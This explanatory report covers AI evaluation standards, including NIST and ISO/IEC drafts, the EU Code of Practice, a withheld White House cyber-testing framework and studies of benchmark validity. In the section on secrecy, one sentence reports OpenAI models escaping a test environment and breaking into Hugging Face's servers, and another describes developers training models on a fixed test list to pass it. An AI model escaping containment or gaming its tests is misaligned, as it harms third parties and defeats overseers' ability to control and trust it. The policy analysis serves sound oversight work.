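# Standards for AI Evaluation: Required Tests, Proof of Reliability and the Evidence Developers Must Supply

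## What an AI evaluation standard is and who writes them

An artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation is a planned test or study that produces evidence about what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has. The model is the trained network, and the system is that network plus its tools, instructions, safeguards and interface. A standard is a published, agreed document of requirements or recommendations for checking work. An AI evaluation standard specifies how to test a model or system, what to record and, sometimes, what result is good enough. Developers, the organisations that train the models, run such tests before they release a product. Regulators, buyers and outside researchers rely on the results or run their own tests. The main standards documents all date from July 2025 or later, and several are still drafts.

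Standards use different verbs for requirements and guidelines, a convention that the US telecommunications agency NTIA described in *Role of Standards* (2024). Requirements contain "shall" or "shall not", and guidelines contain "should", "should not" or "may". If a standard reads "the tester shall run every task five times", an auditor can find that a tester who ran each task once has not met it. If it reads "should" instead, the same tester has ignored a recommendation but broken no requirement. A "shall" binds only those who claim to conform to the standard or who must conform under a law or contract.

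The rule about five runs belongs to a process standard, which governs how people test. A performance standard governs the result, such as "the system shall comply with no more than one harmful request in 10,000". Whoever writes a standard like this must first decide how much harm is tolerable, and NTIA found that technical standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions and may not be equipped to. Some of these decisions are political. For example, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the agency that a standard for auditing bias may have to set how far a system's performance can vary by race or gender before the system counts as biased.

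Many standards bodies publish ways to measure a risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable. These standards stay useful for a long time, but, as NTIA pointed out, compliance with them doesn't show that a developer has managed the risk acceptably. A threshold without a test method is no better, because almost any system will meet a limit of one failure in 10,000 requests if the tester picks easy ones.

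### An evaluation inside a risk assessment

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help an unskilled person carry out a cyberattack. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are in the usual order.

The developer first writes down a scenario in which a person with no training tries to break into a small company's network and lock its files. It then tests the model on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) of 100 hacking exercises, and the model solves 60. This result is only indirect evidence about the scenario, because experts set up the exercises and the model worked alone, whereas a beginner has to know what to ask for and notice when an answer is wrong. So the developer also recruits 80 beginners to attack the same practice network, giving half of them ordinary internet access and the other half the model as well. Two of the 40 without the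 model succeed, compared with ten of the 40 with it. The success rate is 20 percentage points higher with the model (25% versus 5%), though with groups this small the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points.

To estimate the risk, the developer still has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, whether the product's safeguards would stop them, how real networks compare with the practice one, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Finally, the developer compares the risk estimate with an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance about which results make the risk acceptable. If the estimate doesn't meet the criterion, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process.

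European rules for the largest models take a similar approach. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to always assess four risks, including cyber offence, and to compare their estimates of likelihood and severity with predefined risk tiers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the United States, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). At the time, it did not disclose the text, the testing metrics or a starting date, Wang noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Because outsiders could not check anybody's work against the framework, it was not a standard in the ordinary sense.

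### Reliable scores and reliable systems

In AI testing, "reliability" can mean two things. Score reliability is how little a score would change if someone repeated the test with other items, runs or graders. System reliability is how consistently the AI system performs as required under stated conditions.

A test score can be reliable when the system being tested is not, and vice versa. Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses tools and takes many steps on its own, completes a certain kind of job in 70% of attempts. After 10,000 attempts, the tester will have a score within about one point of 70%, and a second tester will get nearly the same result, so the score is very reliable. But the agent is unreliable for a business that needs ten such jobs in a row to succeed, which would happen about 3% of the time if the attempts are independent. Now suppose a system knows 80% of a large subject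 and always gives the same answer to the same question. Although the system is perfectly consistent, it could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 questions right on a test of 20 chosen at random, depending on which ones were drawn.

A phrase like "reliable results" in a standard can be confusing because it may refer to the test score or to the AI system being tested. AI 800-3, a publication by NIST, the US standards institute, deals with the score. It uses data from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how to quantify the uncertainty of measured performance. Researchers at Princeton University focused on the system in their comments on another NIST document. They called accuracy necessary but insufficient, and urged the institute to make reliability a separate objective of evaluation.

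### The authors and the standing of their documents

The most formal route is through ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. National standards bodies take part in their technical committees. Two of these committees, one for software engineering and one for AI, jointly prepared *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025), whose first edition came out in November 2025. It adapts an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and is essentially a process standard, in which testers choose tests based on a system's risks. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development and which is one step short of a full international standard. Companion parts cover verification and validation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and text-generating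 systems.

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary. According to NTIA, they usually take about three years to go from first proposal to publication, and buying all the standards its commenters cited would cost more than $1,700. The agency also found at least one draft on AI assurance that people could read during its development only with membership or access through a national body.

NIST works faster and publishes its documents for free, but it is a measurement institute, not a regulator. Its centre for AI testing began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. US agencies now use "super intelligence" or "SI" to refer to AI in general. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior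 officials to the White House, according to a news report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The centre's best-known document on testing is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released the initial public draft in January 2026, announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. There does not seem to be a final version yet. The centre's news list on the NIST website showed none in early December 2026, and other institutes were still citing the draft in July. A newer draft, NIST SP 2400-801, covers uplift, the difference between what people can accomplish with an AI system and without it. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and is taking comments until 22 February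 2027.

Neither draft is meant to become an ISO standard directly. NIST has a separate pilot project for that purpose, called "zero drafts". NIST says it chooses a topic after public consultation, publishes a concept paper, writes and revises a draft, and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. It hopes to reach consensus faster and to include people who do not normally sit on standards committees. The standards body can still change the text and will probably do so.

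The project has two zero drafts so far. One, on public documentation of models and datasets, reached its initial public draft in July 2026. The other, on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, was still an outline at the end of that month. NIST intends it as a general framework that will not focus on specific methods. The project is unlikely to produce detailed requirements for AI tests soon.

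Governments also write guidance together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it. At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members agreed, among other principles, that evaluators must specify beforehand what they are evaluating for and should report uncertainty. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by UK AISI, the institute that coordinates the Network in 2026, records that participants could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, or on how to test whole systems as opposed to models.

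The Network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, according to the institute's announcement, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It makes recommendations to third-party evaluators and openly builds on the NIST draft. The members limited it to existing automated tests and left agent and safeguard testing, uplift studies, and the interpretation of results to other documents. The document has no legal force in any of the ten jurisdictions.

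### The European Union's two tracks

In the EU, voluntary documents come closer to law than anywhere else. Article 55 of the EU's binding AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The current threshold is more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used in training. The Act is fairly vague about how developers should meet these requirements. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out the steps, which it has since endorsed.

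Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to the same overview, the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for models released before August 2025. When the Code appeared, Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support.

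The safer reading is that the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, while the full legal presumption of conformity belongs to harmonised standards. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's research service, JRC, says the presumption comes from these standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and applies only once the Official Journal of the EU has published them. The Commission's own *General FAQ* describes the codes as voluntary tools to help industry comply. CSET, however, wrote that the Code itself offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory who follows it complies with the Act.

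No such standards are in sight for general-purpose models. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation circulated by the Council of the EU, shows that the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing theirs for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That work ran late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The package included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. At least one standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026 after publication in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert.

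Article 40 of the Act also lets the Commission request standards for general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The Commission has chosen to test the Code first, as MLex reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. Even after a request, the wait could be long. European standards take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed rules to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify the use of "common specifications", a back-up for when no full standard is ready.

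### How a voluntary document comes to bind

A harmonised standard is formally voluntary, but a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. One who does not must prove compliance another way, at its own expense and with less certainty about the outcome. Most firms will find the standard cheaper. This gives the private committees that write standards a share in making law, which is one reason it matters who can see their drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this point on 27 November 2026.

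Law can also incorporate guidance indirectly. When developers who have signed the Code list possible risks, they must take account of any International Network guidance that the EU's authorities have officially endorsed. A recommendation that ten governments issued without power to enforce it could therefore become part of what a European regulator checks.

A government can require a test without legislation by making it a condition of buying an AI system. A developer is still free to ignore the guideline, but then loses the government as a customer. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, is a step in that direction because it provides for evaluation at the procurement stage.

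Private buyers can also make a standard binding by contract. If a hospital's agreement with a supplier requires testing in line with ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a supplier that skips the tests breaches the contract. A contract that only cites "should" statements gives the hospital little to enforce unless the parties turn those statements into duties.

When a developer is sued, a court deciding whether it took reasonable care will look for a standard to judge it by, and published testing practice is an obvious choice, even where no statute mentions it. Following that practice would help the developer's case without necessarily winning it, and courts in different countries will give it different weight. Insurers may apply pressure before any lawsuit. The Box Commons told NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, as well as certification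 and regulatory compliance. That is one organisation's observation, and evidence on how insurers and courts treat AI test results is still limited.

All of these routes impose only the requirements in the document. A law or contract that adopts a process standard makes the process compulsory but does not settle what result is good enough. Under the EU Code, developers set the level of risk they consider acceptable, but they must do so before deciding whether to release a model.

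## Why the lack of standards is called urgent

People who call for AI evaluation standards usually start with how much already depends on test results. Developers' own safety policies tie release decisions and security measures to them, and the EU's AI Act requires testing for the most powerful models. But the tests vary greatly in quality, and regulators have no agreed way to tell whether to trust a score. Even if half the results were good, a regulator who didn't know which half couldn't safely act on any of them.

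### How the argument developed

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) makes an early version of the argument. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, pointed out that a decision not to release a model could cost a company a lot of money, and that the company might challenge the decision in court. It doubted that the evaluations of the time would withstand such scrutiny. In one study it cited, small changes to a prompt's layout shifted some open models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

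Apollo also noted that Google's Gemini Ultra had just beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using a new technique for combining the model's answers. When testers instead took a simple majority vote over 32 sampled answers, GPT-4 scored higher. Both results were correct, but there was no agreement on which method to use, so either company could have claimed the lead.

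Apollo compared the field with the history of aviation. In the early 1900s, pioneers were mostly trying to get planes to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, companies and governments began to agree on good practice, but not yet firmly enough for comprehensive law. Safety standards backed by statistical analysis, with detailed rules that regulators enforced, came only after about 1960. Apollo called a field at that last stage "ready for law" and considered tests for dangerous capabilities to be nowhere near it. Those tests have advanced since then, and the NIST draft on benchmarks and the International Network's document of July 2026 look like the informal agreements of aviation's middle period.

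*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) found that the EU could already compel developers to evaluate general-purpose models, the only jurisdiction able to do so, but that no standards existed for those evaluations. The paper called for standards to ensure that results are free of methodological faults (internal validity) and hold outside the test setting (external validity), and that others can reproduce the results and run the same test on their own equipment.

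Their example of weak external validity was Meta's safety testing of Llama 3. Meta measured how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but did not account for how cheaply users can remove the safeguards with a little extra training. A good score was therefore weak evidence of how risky the model would be in the hands of someone who wanted to misuse it.

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) drew on industries that had been through similar crises. They concluded that tests must track what happens in real use, partly by monitoring products after release. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects, for instance, helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to a warning and adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. By the end of 2023, however, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account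 of how people interact with the system.

Weidinger and colleagues also found that other industries kept revising what they measured. Carmakers and regulators first blamed drivers for accidents, then turned to "crashworthiness", the protection a car gives in a collision. In Europe, they later widened this to include the protection of pedestrians and cyclists. Revision on this scale takes permanent institutions with money and staff, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. This is a much stronger reason to set up such institutions soon than to settle on any particular test soon.

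By 2026, politicians as well as researchers were calling for standards. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) told the administration that a rigorous process for evaluating advanced models needed a basis in statute, and asked for a public and "technically grounded" framework. They argued that clear standards would help national security by preserving American companies' incentives to build trusted models and keeping customers using those models.

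### Laws that outran methods

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Developers were supposed to have harmonised standards to follow by then, but the European standards bodies were running late. When the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it gave the missing standards as a main reason. The amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Late standards were not the only reason for the change, since the package was also meant to make EU digital rules cheaper to follow.

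General-purpose models got no such delay, even though nobody is writing harmonised standards for them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk, take a model off the market and impose fines, powers that Paskov and colleagues listed two years earlier. Its main guide to what counts as a good evaluation is the voluntary Code of Practice.

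A developer that has not signed the Code must persuade the Commission with methods it chooses itself, without knowing in advance whether they will be enough. If the Commission rejects an evaluation and the developer appeals, the Commission has to show that the evaluation was inadequate when no standard defines "adequate". Apollo worried in 2024 about much the same kind of court case.

### The unpublished White House framework

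Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, led to the White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the government has kept from the public. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed when it sued to obtain the framework, says the order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process would determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define. Under the framework, developers would ask the government whether a model is covered and, if so, give the government access up to 30 days before anyone else. The framework would also provide for choosing "trusted partners" to use the model early.

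According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, and its 30-day window replaced an earlier plan for 90 days. The summary warned that participation might be nearly compulsory in practice, because refusing would risk a developer's reputation and invite national security scrutiny. Developers had recently seen the government intervene when, on 12 June, a Commerce Department export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models worldwide within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

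On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review the White House's AI model evaluation framework, which it had no plans to publish (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). An official had told reporters the day before that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

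Protect Democracy requested the text of the government's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government first released 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

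The index of withheld records is the most informative document released so far. It lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 records identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model, mostly in emails to AI labs. Seven pages leave little room for test procedures, so any detailed ones are probably in the classified benchmarking process. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. It also cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

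The framework is separate from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since published cyber tests could give attackers ideas and developers could train their models on the answers. Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation and the criteria for granting access, but not for the benchmarks or the thresholds. In a letter to the president on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations similarly asked to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure, while accepting that the government might withhold some portions. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen.

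The coalition feared that rules known only to the largest companies would entrench those companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the whole idea of "secret, voluntary rules".

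Secrecy also makes it harder to improve the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy noted that people working on this kind of failure cannot find out whether the government tests for it. U.S. Senator Ted Budd (2026) had raised a related concern in June, after reports that officials had told CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Budd supported a larger role for the National Security Agency but asked that CAISI still publish its research where possible, because other researchers build on it.

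### The case for waiting

Some researchers who want standards also worry about adopting them too early. Paskov and colleagues warned that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes this quickly. Test questions leak into training data, models can gain abilities abruptly, and new ways of causing harm appear. ISO and IEC standards usually take about three years to write, so any specific tests in one could be outdated by publication, and developers might still have to run them.

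Developers can also tailor a model to a fixed test. If a standard requires a model to refuse 99% of the requests on a list of 1,000 harmful ones, a developer can train the model on that list until it passes, without making it much safer against requests worded differently. The developer then holds a certificate, and buyers may examine the model less closely because of it.

Large companies can also turn standards to their advantage. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, noted that powerful firms have sometimes pushed for complex standards to make it harder for competitors to enter a market, and that some have influenced the research behind a standard or the membership of the committee that wrote it. Complex standards can be harder on a start-up, which may have to take engineers off its product to do compliance work that a large AI developer can assign to a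 whole team.

Abdu and Jacobs' main concern, however, is where evaluations get their authority. People trust a technical standard partly because experts with different interests have argued over it and reached agreement. In most industries the standard comes first, and evaluators then check products against it. In AI, companies often create the evaluations themselves, and policymakers treat the results as if they rested on the same kind of agreement. Decisions about child safety or elections can then shift from regulators and specialists in those subjects to AI engineers. Passing a test may also mean less than it seems. GPT-4 passed a bar exam, but practising law is quite different from taking an exam. A standards body that hurriedly adopted the developers' favourite benchmarks would give official status to tests with this problem.

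But waiting doesn't solve that problem either. Abdu and Jacobs also observed that companies can pick whichever evaluations suit them, because there is so little agreement on what makes a good one. They were suspicious of some arguments for delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of aeroplanes and cars, and called for funding for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for putting off regulation and leaving industry experts in charge. A more generous reading is possible, since Amodei also said that such funding would make rigorous standards meaningful.

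Opponents of waiting usually reply that a standard can set rules for testing and reporting without prescribing the test questions. Most of the requirements that Paskov and colleagues suggested are of this kind. Testers would have to justify the sample size, record the prompts and tools, show that the questions had not leaked into training, and explain how the test conditions differ from real use. In the dispute over Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, a rule requiring testers to compare models under the same method would have exposed the problem, whether or not people still considered MMLU important. Paskov and colleagues also wanted a permanent taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date.

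A procedural standard answers the worry about fixed tests becoming outdated fairly well, although procedures also become outdated, only more slowly. It does less to prevent box-ticking, because a developer can document a poor test perfectly. It also doesn't remove the cost to small firms. If every developer chooses its own questions, a regulator may be unable to compare their results, however well documented they are. The question of authority depends largely on who sits on the committee and whether outsiders can see the drafts. Still, a procedural standard gives critics the information they need to show that a test is weak, which they often lack at present.

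### Do standards improve outcomes?

Everyone in this debate assumes that standards have effects, good or bad, but there is little evidence about how large they are. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and most of it describes particular cases. There is even less, or none, on emerging technologies such as AI. Lane attributed this to poor data and to people often treating publication of a standard as the goal. Researchers can count the regulations that cite a standard or the products certified to it, but these counts measure the standard's use rather than its benefit.

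Car safety is probably the most encouraging example. The US passed its vehicle safety law in 1966, and a 2015 government report estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, according to Weidinger and colleagues. Ralph Nader, who had campaigned for the law, gave much of the credit to mandatory standards that the government enforced. The total does not show how many lives carmakers would have saved without the law, and it starts counting six years before the law passed. Even if the standards deserve most of the credit, a voluntary standard for running benchmarks could have a much smaller effect, because the car standards were compulsory and regulators recalled millions of defective vehicles.

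Lane proposed borrowing methods that economists use to assess social programmes. The people writing a standard would first set out a "theory of change", an account of how their work is supposed to lead to an outcome such as fewer errors. They would then use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the standard, known as the counterfactual.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms adopting a testing standard go from 10 serious failures per 1,000 deployments to 6 in a year. It is tempting to credit the standard with preventing four. But if firms that did not adopt it went from 12 to 9 over the same year, failures were falling anyway. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

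(6 − 10) − (9 − 12) = −1

So the standard prevented about one failure per 1,000 deployments, if the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. That is a big assumption, because firms that volunteer for a standard may already be more careful, as Lane pointed out, and many follow several standards at once. Better testing could also make adopters look worse at first, because they would find failures that other firms miss. If the other firms copy the published standard, the comparison will understate its effect.

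This approach is well established in medicine and development economics, but nobody has yet applied it to AI standards, or to standards in general. It can be expensive with randomised trials and fairly cheap with existing data. Either way, researchers need measurements from before the standard takes effect. NIST's benchmark guidance is still a draft, so there may be time to collect them.

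## Stating the claim and choosing the types of test

Lane wanted the writers of a standard to set out in advance what it should achieve. A standard should likewise require the developer to write down the claim a test is meant to support before anyone runs the test. Otherwise the developer can choose a claim to fit the scores. The written claim should name the exact version of the model or system, the ability or tendency in question, the people and conditions it covers, and the result that would prove it wrong.

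In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for NIST's AI testing centre, Keller, Steed and Bergman observed that in many evaluations, the evaluators don't state precisely what they measured. Their example was a claim about a model's mathematical reasoning based on how many maths problems it answered correctly. Mathematical reasoning is the construct here, meaning the ability or tendency that the test should measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it.

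In NIST's outline for a standard on testing, an organisation similarly states its objectives, derives requirements from them, and then picks its methods. The outline also warns that some properties are testable in theory but not in practice. In those cases the developer should narrow the claim or record that nobody has tested it. Without such a rule, a developer can run whatever test is available and keep the original claim unchanged.

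### From a scenario to a score

To design a test, a developer starts with a scenario, such as an untrained person breaking into a company's network, and picks a construct that matters in it. They then choose a task that draws on the construct and a rule for turning the answers into a score. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are sound.

In the break-in scenario, a beginner can look up facts about computer security but may find it harder to work out why a command failed. A knowledge test doesn't cover that skill, though a developer might choose one because question sets already exist. Some developers have no scenario to start from. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

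A developer with a sensible construct can still choose an unsuitable task. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Some tasks also require an extra skill, such as formatting. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the paper's review require answers in a specific format, and a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong receives no credit.

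Scoring can also make it unclear which construct a test measures. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Desai, Truong and colleagues pointed out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) that a model that picks John may be biased or may simply reason badly. The accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

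Finally, the developer may claim more than a good score supports. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems whose creators called it useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues judged it a generally valid test of school maths. They were less sure that it tests reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, which the creators did not measure separately. Models also did much worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. So a high score on GSM8K is decent evidence that a model can solve such problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons well in general.

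### How often benchmarks measure what they claim to

To find out how common these faults are, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to cut these to 522, and 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about the construct, the task, the scoring and the authors' claims.

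Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions covered a disputed idea such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from easily available datasets. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, convincing or not.

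The review's exact percentages are less reliable than its overall findings. Two experts coded each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist under eight headings:

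- define the construct
- measure nothing else
- sample the items properly
- admit the limits of reused data
- prepare for leaks into training data
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, and they recommend publishing the completed checklist with an explanation for each item skipped. A standard could adopt that rule almost unchanged, because the rule is easy to audit and leaves room for unusual tests.

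Desai and colleagues assessed validity by comparing models' scores across benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different things should agree less. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight of the benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems. Among the rest, benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. For bias and refusal, some correlations were around zero or negative. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, however, ranked the models so similarly that the two labels may not describe separate abilities.

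The scoring method sometimes affected model rankings more than the subject being tested. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared construct (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

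Weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies. The analysis also did not control for general ability, which raises scores on many tests and could account for part of the BBQ result. Some benchmarks did pass, including OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. It fitted its own label far better than any of the ability labels the researchers tried.

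If a standard only requires a "bias test", a developer could meet it by reporting BBQ accuracy alone. The standard could instead require the developer to show that the chosen benchmark agrees more with other tests of the same construct than with tests of general ability. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so anyone who creates a new benchmark can make this comparison with fairly little work.

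### How the EU Code defines rigour

Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must carry out their main evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". The safety chapter defines this as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and suggests ways to demonstrate each.

To show that a test has internal validity, meaning that its method is free of faults, a developer can point to large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting a real effect), and controls for confounding variables. The developer can also keep test data out of training, repeat the test under varied conditions, read the transcripts closely, and check whether human graders agree.

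The Code suggests that developers show external validity, meaning that results hold outside the test, by describing the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. Developers can show that results are reproducible through peer review or by having others independently reproduce them, or by giving the EU's AI Office the data, code and elicitation techniques. Elicitation techniques adjust prompts, tools, computation or training to bring out a model's full capabilities.

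These are examples of what a developer may do, so a signatory that never calculates statistical power hasn't automatically broken the Code. The suggestions for external validity are also thin, because a developer can describe every difference between a practice network and a real one without learning whether the result carries over to the real one. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) would help an auditor more, because it sorts suggested practices for the same three qualities by stage, from design to documentation.

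The definition omits construct validity. A BBQ accuracy score could come from a large sample, stay the same on every repeat and still mostly reflect reasoning rather than bias. An auditor objecting to this score would have to rely on the suggestion about confounding variables, or on a separate requirement that the methods suit the model and the risk. It would be simpler for the Code to name construct validity as a fourth quality.

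### From a test result to a risk

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They follow an ISO/IEC guide on safety in defining risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. Even a valid, rigorous test score measures neither of these, so it is one input to the analysis rather than an estimate of risk.

The Code makes the same distinction. Developers combine their evaluations with information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents. They then trace how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring the model after release.

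A rough calculation for a cyberattack shows how much the other inputs matter:

extra damage per year = A × s × u × r × d

The extra damage per year is A × s × u × r × d, where A is the number of attempted attacks per year in which someone turns to the model, s is the share of those that get past its safeguards, and u is the increase in the success rate measured in a trial. The factor r reduces that increase because real networks are harder to attack than the practice one, and d is the damage from each successful attack. In two invented cases, the trial result is the same, an increase of 20 percentage points, and each successful attack does $50,000 of damage. With 100 attempts, s = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the extra damage is $10,000 a year. With 10,000 attempts, s = 0.5 and r = 0.5, it is $25 million a year.

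The formula also leaves out people who attempt an attack only because the model exists. Counting them would be hard. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for advanced systems, whose abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software used with them.

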